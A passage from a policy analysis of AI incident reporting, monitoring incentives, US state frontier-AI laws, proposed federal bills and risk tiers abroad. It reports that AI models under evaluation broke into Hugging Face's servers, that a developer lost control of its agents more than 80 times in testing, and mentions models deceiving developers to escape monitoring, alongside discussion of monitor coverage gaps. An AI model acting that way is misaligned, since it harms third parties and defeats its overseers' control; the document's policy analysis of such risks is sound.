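OpenAI's disclosure was also less voluntary than it seems, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was investigating it. Under a rule like the EPA's, with unauthorised internet access as the violation, the 21 days would have started when any employee had good reason to suspect it and would have run out in June. OpenAI would have missed the deadline by about a month, even though it went public within two days of its security alert. A deadline like this gives a company a reason to pass what one team sees to the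 people who can act on it.

After the incident, OpenAI asked California to extend its law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure 18 days earlier. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for clear rules on reporting incidents. A developer that has already disclosed its failures has an interest in making its rivals disclose theirs.

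### Money, coverage, speed or reports

Before the incident, OpenAI had invested heavily in software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The software covered many of its largest training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it was not running on the evaluations involved. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since the company improved the software knowing what had happened. In 2026, outside testers also found gaps in a leading developer's internal monitoring. Spending on monitoring therefore doesn't prove coverage, and a reward based on spending could have paid OpenAI a large sum even though the evaluations were unmonitored. Like a tax credit, it would also encourage companies to relabel ordinary work as monitoring.

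A reward based on coverage, the share of a system's activity that somebody monitors, comes closer to what a regulator wants. But a simple percentage is easy to game. If a developer monitors 980 of its 1,000 training and test runs, it can advertise 98% coverage even if the other 20 are tests of the system's hacking ability with the safeguards off. The regulator should therefore give the most weight to the most dangerous activity. A developer could also claim full coverage while using software that rarely raises an alert, or while employing nobody to read the alerts.

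A regulator can check how thorough a developer's monitoring is by having testers plant faults and count how many the developer finds. Suppose testers slip 100 known errors into each CV vendor's records. The careful vendor finds 80 of them and reports 40 real errors, while the careless one finds 10 and reports 5 real errors. Dividing the real errors reported by the share of planted errors found gives an estimated total of 50 real errors for each vendor (40 ÷ 0.8 and 5 ÷ 0.1), which suggests their tools are equally faulty. The estimate is reliable only if planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Developers could also tune their monitors to recognise the planted errors, so testers would have to keep them secret and change them often. Testers also can't plant kinds of faults that nobody has thought of, so the method can't measure how well a developer would find them.

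Fast detection matters because a fault does less damage if someone stops it early. But the measured time depends on which events it runs between. In the Hugging Face case, 68 days passed between the first message on 12 May and the security alert on 19 July. The alert came 8 days after the first break-in at Hugging Face and 2 days before the public announcement. A company would prefer to advertise the 2 days. A reward for speed could also discourage developers from searching for old faults, because finding a bias that had gone unnoticed for three years would sharply raise a vendor's average detection time. Planted faults avoid both problems, since the testers know when they planted them.

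A regulator can reduce the penalty for each fault that a company reports and fixes, and ignore the total number of reports. If it rewarded the number of reports, a vendor could split one faulty update into 500 incidents, one for each applicant, or report trivial errors and withhold serious ones. Penalising the number of reports would be worse, because the easiest way for a company to improve its record would be to stop looking for faults.

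The planted test would also let a regulator tell which developers had looked properly for faults, which the penalty scheme could not do. The regulator could reserve its largest discounts for developers that pass the test and its largest fines for those that fail it and then turn out to have a serious fault. Testing the CV tool's vendor would be fairly cheap, since officials could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age and see whether the vendor notices any difference in how its tool ranks them. Frontier developers would have to let testers into their internal systems, which would cost more and create security risks.

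None of these discounts would motivate a vendor that faces no fine, as under the Texas law when a tool discriminates by accident.

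## What do mandatory reports and audits add?

Three American states have passed AI safety laws that are backed by fines and apply to the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires these companies to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report certain incidents to the state. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to follow the same pattern. Illinois added a yearly independent audit in SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July.

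### What the three laws require

All three laws cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The CV vendor is far below both thresholds, so none of these laws requires anything of it.

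A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the states define that risk almost identically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover harms such as a hiring tool unfairly rejecting job applicants, even if it rejects a million of them.

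Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists what a developer's framework must describe in California, including how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights, and uses outsiders to assess risks. When it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments and their results.

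Smaller developers of frontier models can publish much less. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), their reports need only basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions, and do not have to discuss risk.

The main differences between the states are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
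|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous channel inside the company |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

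California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Illinois also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. SB 315 leaves a developer's other legal duties intact, unlike SB 3444, a failed Illinois bill that offered immunity in return for similar documents.

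These laws close some of the gaps that companies found in their pledges. OpenAI used its own judgment to decide that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. It now has to apply a definition based on computing power, although outsiders can rarely check how much computing power it used. If Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the threshold, publishing its model card late would now break the law. Google might still argue that an experimental release doesn't count, because Illinois exempts access given mainly for research or evaluation.

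A legal duty to publish also changes how much a developer loses by disclosing. K, the advantage to rivals, matters less when the developer can read its rivals' documents too, and a law can provide assurance that rivals will publish, which no pledge could do. L, the losses from lawsuits and damage to reputation, probably falls less, because injured people can still sue.

### Trust but verify

The developer still decides most of what its framework contains. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis described SB 53 as a flexible law whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. The approach came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". The report followed Governor Newsom's request for expert advice after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

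*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind mandatory reports and audits. Officials face an evidence dilemma, because writing rules too early may lock in the wrong methods, but waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. Since developers have much of the expertise, the state lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use the findings to write better rules.

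Because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, an ambitious framework carries legal risk, which gives cautious developers a reason to word theirs vaguely. Suppose one company promises to test every model for four dangers and skips one test. It has broken its framework and could be fined up to $1 million. A competitor that promised to test "where appropriate" could skip all four tests and argue that it had complied.

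The laws limit this only slightly. A framework must address every required topic, and in Illinois a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause training as long as it explained why, which it did anyway.

California's SB 53 is weaker on verification than on disclosure. According to Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (January 2026), the law "merely provides disclosure of intent", while adequate governance requires verified compliance. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit.

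### California's first year

Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI followed in May with its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

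OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for any of them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not assess loss of control, the danger the summer's incidents had made most pressing.

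Whether this broke the law depends on how a court would read OpenAI's two frameworks together. A court might count one violation for each release, for a maximum fine of $3 million, or one for each of the twelve missing tiers, for a maximum of $12 million. Because OpenAI published its framework, anyone can check its reports and see that a tier is missing. Outsiders had no such way to check the company's promise of computing power for its safety team.

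The state was less successful at learning about incidents. A California official concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether companies had to report any of the past year's incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Companies publicly disclosed dozens of cases in which they lost control of a model, which is more than SB 53 clearly required them to report.

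California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored its own policies. He also alleges that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

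Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major developer has identified. The spokesperson said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office.

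No court has tested these claims, and the figure of 80 may be wrong. It came from an investigator who had subpoena powers but still lacked a full list. A regulator that relied on SB 53's incident reports could have missed most of these cases, since few of them are likely to have injured anyone.

Ziosi and her co-authors still call SB 53, much of which New York and Illinois have copied, a critical first step. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also leave some basic questions open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answers. One joined the California office that receives the reports, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

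Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said SB 53 "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". In December Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which the Secure AI Project supports. The bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to disclose losses of control like those of 2026, and let a state agency shut models down in an emergency.

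### How the Illinois audit works

SB 315 adds some of the missing verification by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The developer must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises without taking notes.

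Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about weapons and have two outside biologists review the answers before release. The auditor finds from the records that the developer asked all 200 questions but released the model after only one biologist had replied. If this is a material deviation, the auditor must describe it in the report, explain why it happened and recommend any improvements. The auditor must also state whether the developer substantially complied overall, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

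Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. The attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million from the developer for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty for skipping the audit is the same.

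Suppose the framework had promised only 50 questions and no outside review. If the developer asked the 50 questions, the auditor would find that it had kept its promise, because the audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework and the act sets no minimum number or quality of tests. An auditor would probably catch the kind of omission that the Midas Project alleged, but might have nothing to report about a developer that promised very little.

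The state also depends heavily on the auditor, because the act entitles officials who ask for the report only to a version with the permitted redactions. The audit covers the part of the act on frameworks and publication. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a separate part, so an auditor need not check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

Even so, these rules are stricter than anything in the White House accord. Its signatories have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but the accord sets no comparable terms for those auditors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification a significant new requirement, because earlier laws relied on documents that developers wrote themselves.

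Early versions of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but legislators removed the clause before passing the bill in June 2025. Later amendments, which brought the act closer to SB 53, did not restore it. Illinois has since shown that such a requirement can become law. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 with the audit included, and the state enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

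### The case against compulsion

Companies that must publish a document every year may reuse last year's text, keep their promises general and redact whatever might interest a competitor. Legislators can require material that is harder to recycle, such as the random samples of test questions and answers that signers of the EU code send to the AI Office. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries, which should make it easier to compare companies and spot text that never changes. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Neither Illinois rule would force a developer to run a difficult test.

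Weak enforcement is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer has promised to run tests that cost $5 million, and skipping them counts as one violation. In California, the company would save at least $4 million even if the state caught it and imposed the maximum fine. In Illinois, a repeat offender would still save $2 million. The EU's maximum fines are far larger for big developers because they rise with turnover.

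However, the fine is only part of what a developer risks. A confirmed violation would embarrass it in front of customers and give prosecutors and injured people evidence to use under other laws. Bonta's demand for OpenAI's profits could cost the company far more than SB 53's penalties. Illinois funds enforcement by requiring large developers to cover the cost of administering its act. If that cost $3 million a year and six companies shared it equally, each would pay $500,000, which is trivial for a business with over $500 million in revenue. But a small state agency also needs staff who understand frontier models, and it has to compete for them with the companies it supervises.

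The objection that these laws cost smaller firms too much is the weakest, because the laws don't cover most small firms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", where companies limit their growth or reorganise to stay below the line. The revenue threshold seems unlikely to have this effect. If the duties cost $4 million a year, a company approaching the $500 million threshold would gain by staying below it only if further growth would add less than $4 million to its annual profit. Splitting the business in two would not help, because the laws count affiliates' revenue.

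Computing power is easier to adjust. A developer could stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations, although Illinois also counts any later fine-tuning. Small companies that train frontier models must publish the basic report whatever their revenue. By contrast, an early federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

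Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in each state, but these three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a de facto national standard. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet the ordinary deadline in all three states.

Rules also go out of date quickly, and defenders of SB 53 cite this to justify its design. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer can update its tests every few months without waiting for legislators.

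The first year supports this only in part. Companies could revise their frameworks freely, but the statute's fixed definitions became outdated. Just over six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, and the state concluded that the incident did not have to be reported.

Lawmakers could have left those definitions to officials. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts of the bill gave the attorney general power to update them, but the final law only lets the state's technology department recommend changes to the legislature. A better definition would also help. The Great American AI Act draft did not require an incident to have caused harm, so it could have covered some near misses that the state laws leave out. Unlike the state laws, though, it did not cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

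### The bills in Congress

Some campaigners think compulsory publication is not enough. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They complained that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

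By early December lawmakers had put forward three major proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original version in July. It required large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* notes.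 Trahan's revised version would no longer override stronger state laws, but Obernolte no longer formally supports the bill. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would keep much of the freedom they have in California.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government licensed it. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as they would under FRONTIER.

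The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that affected other people. The government could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight.

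Requiring approval would fix the main weakness of the state laws, because a developer could no longer satisfy the regulator by keeping a very modest promise. But officials could approve a model based on confidential tests, and customers would learn only that it had passed. To inform the public, a law that requires approval would still need a separate duty to publish.

Approval also demands far more of the regulator, because somebody has to judge a model before approving it, whereas a state can accept a published framework without understanding it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal approval scheme, warns that the requirement would be effective only if the agency could keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more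 independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favours SAFE's approach over the other two, provided the government can hire enough evaluators.

Congress has moved slowly so far. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one on transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). FRONTIER and MONITOR will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. SAFE would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029.

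## At what level of risk do voluntary measures stop being enough?

The three state laws leave out almost every company that makes AI products, including the CV vendor and any firm that sells banks a tool for scoring borrowers. Governments still have to decide what to ask of these companies. A common answer is to rely on voluntary measures for low-risk applications and impose legal duties from medium risk upward.

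### The argument and a test for it

The reasoning behind that answer can be set out in steps:

1. Voluntary schemes leave some firms out.
2. The firms that stay out tend to be the riskier ones.
3. The public can tolerate the harm those firms cause if it is small and easy to undo, but not if it is serious.
4. Medium-risk applications can do serious harm.
5. So medium-risk applications need legal duties, while voluntary measures are enough for low-risk ones.

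The second step, self-selection, holds mainly for schemes that make firms reveal something. Undemanding schemes attract risky firms too, but without necessarily changing how they behave. The conclusion also depends on something missing from the list, which is that a duty would prevent enough harm to justify its cost. A simple test includes that condition. A rule pays when

(1 − s) × H × e > C

where H is the harm a tier of applications is expected to cause in a year, s is the share of that harm that volunteers cover, e is the share of the remaining harm that a rule would prevent, and C is the rule's yearly cost. Volunteers cover harm when they already take the care that the rule would require.

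Because s is the share of harm that members cause, it can be much lower than the share of firms that join a scheme. If eight of ten vendors join but the other two cause 60% of the harm, s is 0.4.

Two invented cases show how the test works:

| | Low tier | Medium tier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly expected harm (H) | $10 million | $200 million |
| Share that volunteers cover (s) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of the rest that a rule would prevent (e) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
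| Yearly cost of the rule (C) | $5 million | $10 million |
| Harm prevented | $1.2 million | $36 million |
| Does the rule pay? | No | Yes |

These results agree with the tier argument but depend little on self-selection. Even if nobody volunteered in the low tier, the rule would prevent only $3 million of harm, less than it would cost. In the medium tier, the rule would be worth its cost until volunteers covered five-sixths of the harm. Participation determines whether the rule is worthwhile only in cases between these two. For example, if a tier caused $50 million of harm and the rule cost $10 million, the rule would be worth its cost only if volunteers covered less than a third of the harm.

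The firms that refused to volunteer are also the most likely to ignore a law, which lowers e, the share of the harm not covered by volunteers that the law prevents. The medium-tier rule can tolerate some noncompliance, since it is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than about 8% of that harm.

### What the test leaves out

The test compares having a rule with having none, so a weak rule can pass. Suppose the government required medium-tier developers only to register their products, at a cost of $2 million, and this prevented 3% of the uncovered harm. The rule would prevent $3.6 million of harm and pass the test with a net gain of $1.6 million, compared with $26 million for the full rule.

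It also leaves out rewards. Suppose the government spent $3 million on incentives that raised s in the medium tier from 0.4 to 0.7. The new volunteers would prevent $18 million of harm, for a net gain of $15 million. Adding a rule would then prevent another $18 million of harm at a cost of $10 million, bringing the total net gain to $23 million. That is less than the $26 million from the rule alone, because the government would have paid firms to do what the rule was about to require. Rewards make more sense when the rule is years away, or when they pay for work beyond what the law requires.

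Expected harm is an average, so it can be the same for many small losses and a small chance of disaster. A million people losing $200 each and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 billion catastrophe both have an expected harm of $200 million. But nobody could undo the catastrophe or fully compensate for it, so a cautious government would accept a more expensive rule in the second case.

Finally, the test adds up dollars regardless of who loses them. The CV vendor and its customers would bear the cost of a rule, while rejected applicants would gain from it. Many people also think that rejecting someone because of her age wrongs her in a way that a cheaper subscription for employers can't offset.

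### How the EU, Vietnam and India draw the line

The EU's AI Act sorts applications into four groups. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk ones, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A third group has only transparency duties. The rest, which include spam filters and most uses of AI in video games, have almost no duties.

*Article 95* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires officials to "encourage and facilitate" voluntary codes of conduct for applications below high risk. Developers that follow such a code choose to meet some or all of the requirements for high-risk systems. *Recital 165* in the Act's preamble (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) suggests adapting those requirements to the lower risk and drawing on practices such as model cards.

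These codes offer developers much less than the EU's code for general-purpose models, which gives signers an easier way to meet duties they already have. The reward, R, is close to zero for a company below the high-risk line because it has no such duties, so regulators have little supervision to lighten and no fine to reduce.

The transparency duties in the third group are compulsory. A chatbot's developer must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Developers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the marking duty applied immediately to systems launched from 2 August 2026, while older systems had until 2 December. But neither duty requires a developer to assess the harm its product could do or monitor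 how it behaves after release.

Vietnam's law on AI, in force since 1 March 2026, sorts systems into three risk tiers. The government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines high-risk systems as those that could significantly harm life, health, people's rights and interests, or national security. Medium-risk systems are those that could confuse, influence or manipulate users who don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. All other systems are low-risk.

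A company that puts a medium-risk system on the market must classify it, prepare a dossier to support the classification and notify the science ministry before launch. It must tell users that they are dealing with AI and mark any sound, images or video that the system generates. If inspectors ask, it must explain the system's purpose, main input data and safety measures, but it does not have to disclose source code or trade secrets. Officials monitor these systems through reports, random checks or assessments by independent organisations.

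For low-risk systems, the law encourages developers to disclose basic information and follow technical standards. Officials normally inspect these systems only after an incident or a complaint. But the duty to report serious incidents applies to every risk tier. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) says companies have 72 hours to report urgent cases and five working days for others.

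The medium-risk dossier must describe how the company manages risk, so it is a modest risk assessment, but the law doesn't require the company to publish it. Enforcement may also be weak at first. Lawmakers dropped penalties based on revenue, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties*. Three months after the law took effect, Tilleke & Gibbins noted that the government had not yet opened the online portal that companies are supposed to use to notify the ministry.

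India relies on voluntary measures for now. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) see no need for a separate AI law at this stage, because existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, cover many of the risks. The guidelines suggest that low-risk applications may need only basic commitments, such as transparency reports and a way for people to complain, but that high-risk applications in fields such as health and finance may need additional safeguards.

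The committee proposed four kinds of incentive for firms that adopt voluntary measures: access to regulatory sandboxes, official certificates or ratings, technical help, and venture capital directed to responsible firms. Its sandboxes would be more open than those in Texas or the EU. A company would receive some legal immunity only if its trial resulted in a public account of what it tested, which safeguards it used and what risks it saw. The committee also wanted a national database where companies could report incidents without risking penalties.

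Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, doubts that voluntary measures will be enough. She warns that responsible companies could bear the burden of compliance while irresponsible ones avoid it, and that dominant firms could shape the standards to suit themselves. She thinks voluntary commitments may work under conditions that include a competitive market, independent audits and a way for injured people to get redress. In her view, India lacks a competitive market because a few large companies dominate several layers of its AI industry. She would also make incident reporting compulsory and public.

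The three systems would treat some familiar applications as follows:

| Application | Harm it could do | EU | Vietnam | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Low | Voluntary code | Low: voluntary disclosure | Basic commitments |
| Customer-service chatbot | Usually low | Must tell users it is AI | Medium if users could mistake it for a person | Basic commitments |
| CV-ranking tool | Medium | High-risk duties | High on the general definition | Voluntary measures and existing law |
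| Tool that diagnoses disease from scans | High | High-risk duties | High on the general definition | Additional safeguards and existing law |

Morrison Foerster reports that the Vietnamese government has also issued a list of 46 high-risk systems, so Vietnam's entries for the last two tools are less certain than the others.

EU lawmakers have in effect accepted the tier argument for the CV tool by imposing duties on it, but they classify it as high-risk. Vietnam's medium-risk tier mainly covers the risk of deception. An applicant whom the CV tool wrongly rejects loses the job whether or not she knows that software made the decision, so telling her that the employer uses AI would help her little. A government that imposed duties on medium-risk systems but copied Vietnam's definition of medium risk would therefore fail to address the harm that the tier argument is about.

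### Small harms to many people

Legislators usually classify applications by the harm they could do to one person, but H depends on how many people use them. Suppose a shopping assistant nudges each user into spending $2 a year more than necessary. Each loss is small, and anyone could return the goods, but 50 million users would together lose $100 million a year. With s at 0.4 and e at 0.3, a rule would prevent $18 million of that loss and would be worth adopting even if it cost $10 million.

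The Indian committee gives a more worrying example, warning that recommendation algorithms can harm children's long-term mental development because they prioritize engagement over well-being. A single recommended video may do no harm, so officials who assessed one recommendation at a time would mostly miss the problem.

The EU has already had to move one kind of product to a stricter tier. Before July 2026, the AI Act dealt with faked images of real people mainly by requiring labels, which do little for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude photograph of her. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then banned AI systems made to produce intimate images of people without their consent, on the grounds that they "enable abuse at scale". It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital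 Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, after the apps had spread widely.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by counting users. Vietnam classifies systems partly by the range of their users and the scale of their effects. The count has to be updated, however, because a chatbot with 1,000 users at launch may have 10 million a year later.

### Finding the middle

Medium risk is harder to recognise than high or low risk. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) avoids this difficulty by using only two tiers. One covers fields where human intervention is crucial and full automation is unsafe, and the other covers fields where users can decide for themselves with the help of disclaimers and information. This makes classification simpler but makes each decision matter more. A company just above the line would face every duty and a company just below it would face none, so both would spend money arguing about where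 the line falls.

Other critics object to fixed categories altogether. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the AI Act regulates some areas too heavily and others too lightly. Lawmakers drew up the Act's closed lists of high-risk uses with little empirical evidence and without weighing each use's benefits against its risks. Under such a list, a tool that ranks six applicants for a bakery falls into the same category as one that screens a million people for a supermarket chain. An industry association, CCIA Europe, supported the paper, which may bear on its complaints about over-regulation. Ebers still supports risk-based regulation and thinks that guidelines and later amendments could fix the Act.

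A regulator that judged each product individually would avoid these mistakes but would need far more staff, and companies could not tell in advance which rules applied to them. Fixed lists are cruder but more predictable. The EU has been adjusting its own list, and the 2026 regulation narrows the definition of "safety component", which is used to classify some AI inside products as high-risk. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component.

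The test makes the problem of definition look less severe. A regulator doesn't need to know the exact value of H, only whether it is above

C ÷ ((1 − s) × e)

With the medium-tier figures, that is $10 million ÷ (0.6 × 0.3), or about $56 million. Officials who believed that hiring tools cause between $100 million and $400 million of harm a year could regulate them without narrowing that estimate. Officials who estimated the harm at between $20 million and $100 million would need better evidence first, and a low-cost requirement to report incidents would be a sensible way to get it.

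### Models that cross tiers

A general-purpose model doesn't naturally belong to a single risk tier. The frontier developer in the CV example might rent the same model to the makers of a spam filter, a hiring tool and a hospital's diagnostic system. If a fault in the model added $50,000 a year to the expected harm from each of 1,000 low-risk products, the total would be $50 million a year, even though each vendor could truthfully report that its own product does little damage.

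*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that officials can't see a model's dangerous abilities by examining any single application, because the model acquires them in training and passes them on to every product built on it. The paper maps the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions it covers were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required a model's developer to evaluate it.

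Most of the duties that did exist fell on companies that use, buy or sell applications. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern how a system is used as what it can do, so officials often have to wait for harm before they can act. India's committee chose this approach deliberately, because it prefers to govern applications through existing regulators rather than regulate the underlying technology.

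Unlike Schwab and colleagues, Ebers regards the EU's separate category for general-purpose models as inconsistent with a true risk-based approach. They disagree about whether risk belongs to a model or to its use, and the answer depends on the harm. Age bias in the CV tool comes partly from how the vendor adapted the model and how employers use the rankings, so a duty on the application makes sense. If a model can help someone make a weapon, it can do so through any product that lets users ask it freely, and only its developer can test for this properly. A system of tiers for applications therefore needs separate rules for models, as the EU has.

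The third step of the tier argument, that harm is tolerable if it is easy to undo, is harder to apply to models with public weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, note that a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Users can remove its safeguards and ignore later repairs. A compulsory assessment may therefore be justified even for a release that looks harmless, if the developer could never reverse it.

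### Companies that choose their own tier

The company that classifies a system's risk is often the one with the most to gain from a low classification. Suppose a CV vendor would spend $150,000 a year to meet the requirements of the correct tier and nothing in the tier below. If it has a 5% chance each year of being caught in the wrong tier, the penalty would have to exceed $3 million to outweigh the saving.

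Few small companies face penalties of that size. Under the AI Act, a small firm's maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a share of its annual revenue. For a breach of the duties for high-risk systems, that share is 3%, so a vendor with $2 million in annual revenue would owe at most $60,000. It would save money by misclassifying its tool even if it were fined every year. A regulator's power to take the tool off the market is a much stronger deterrent.

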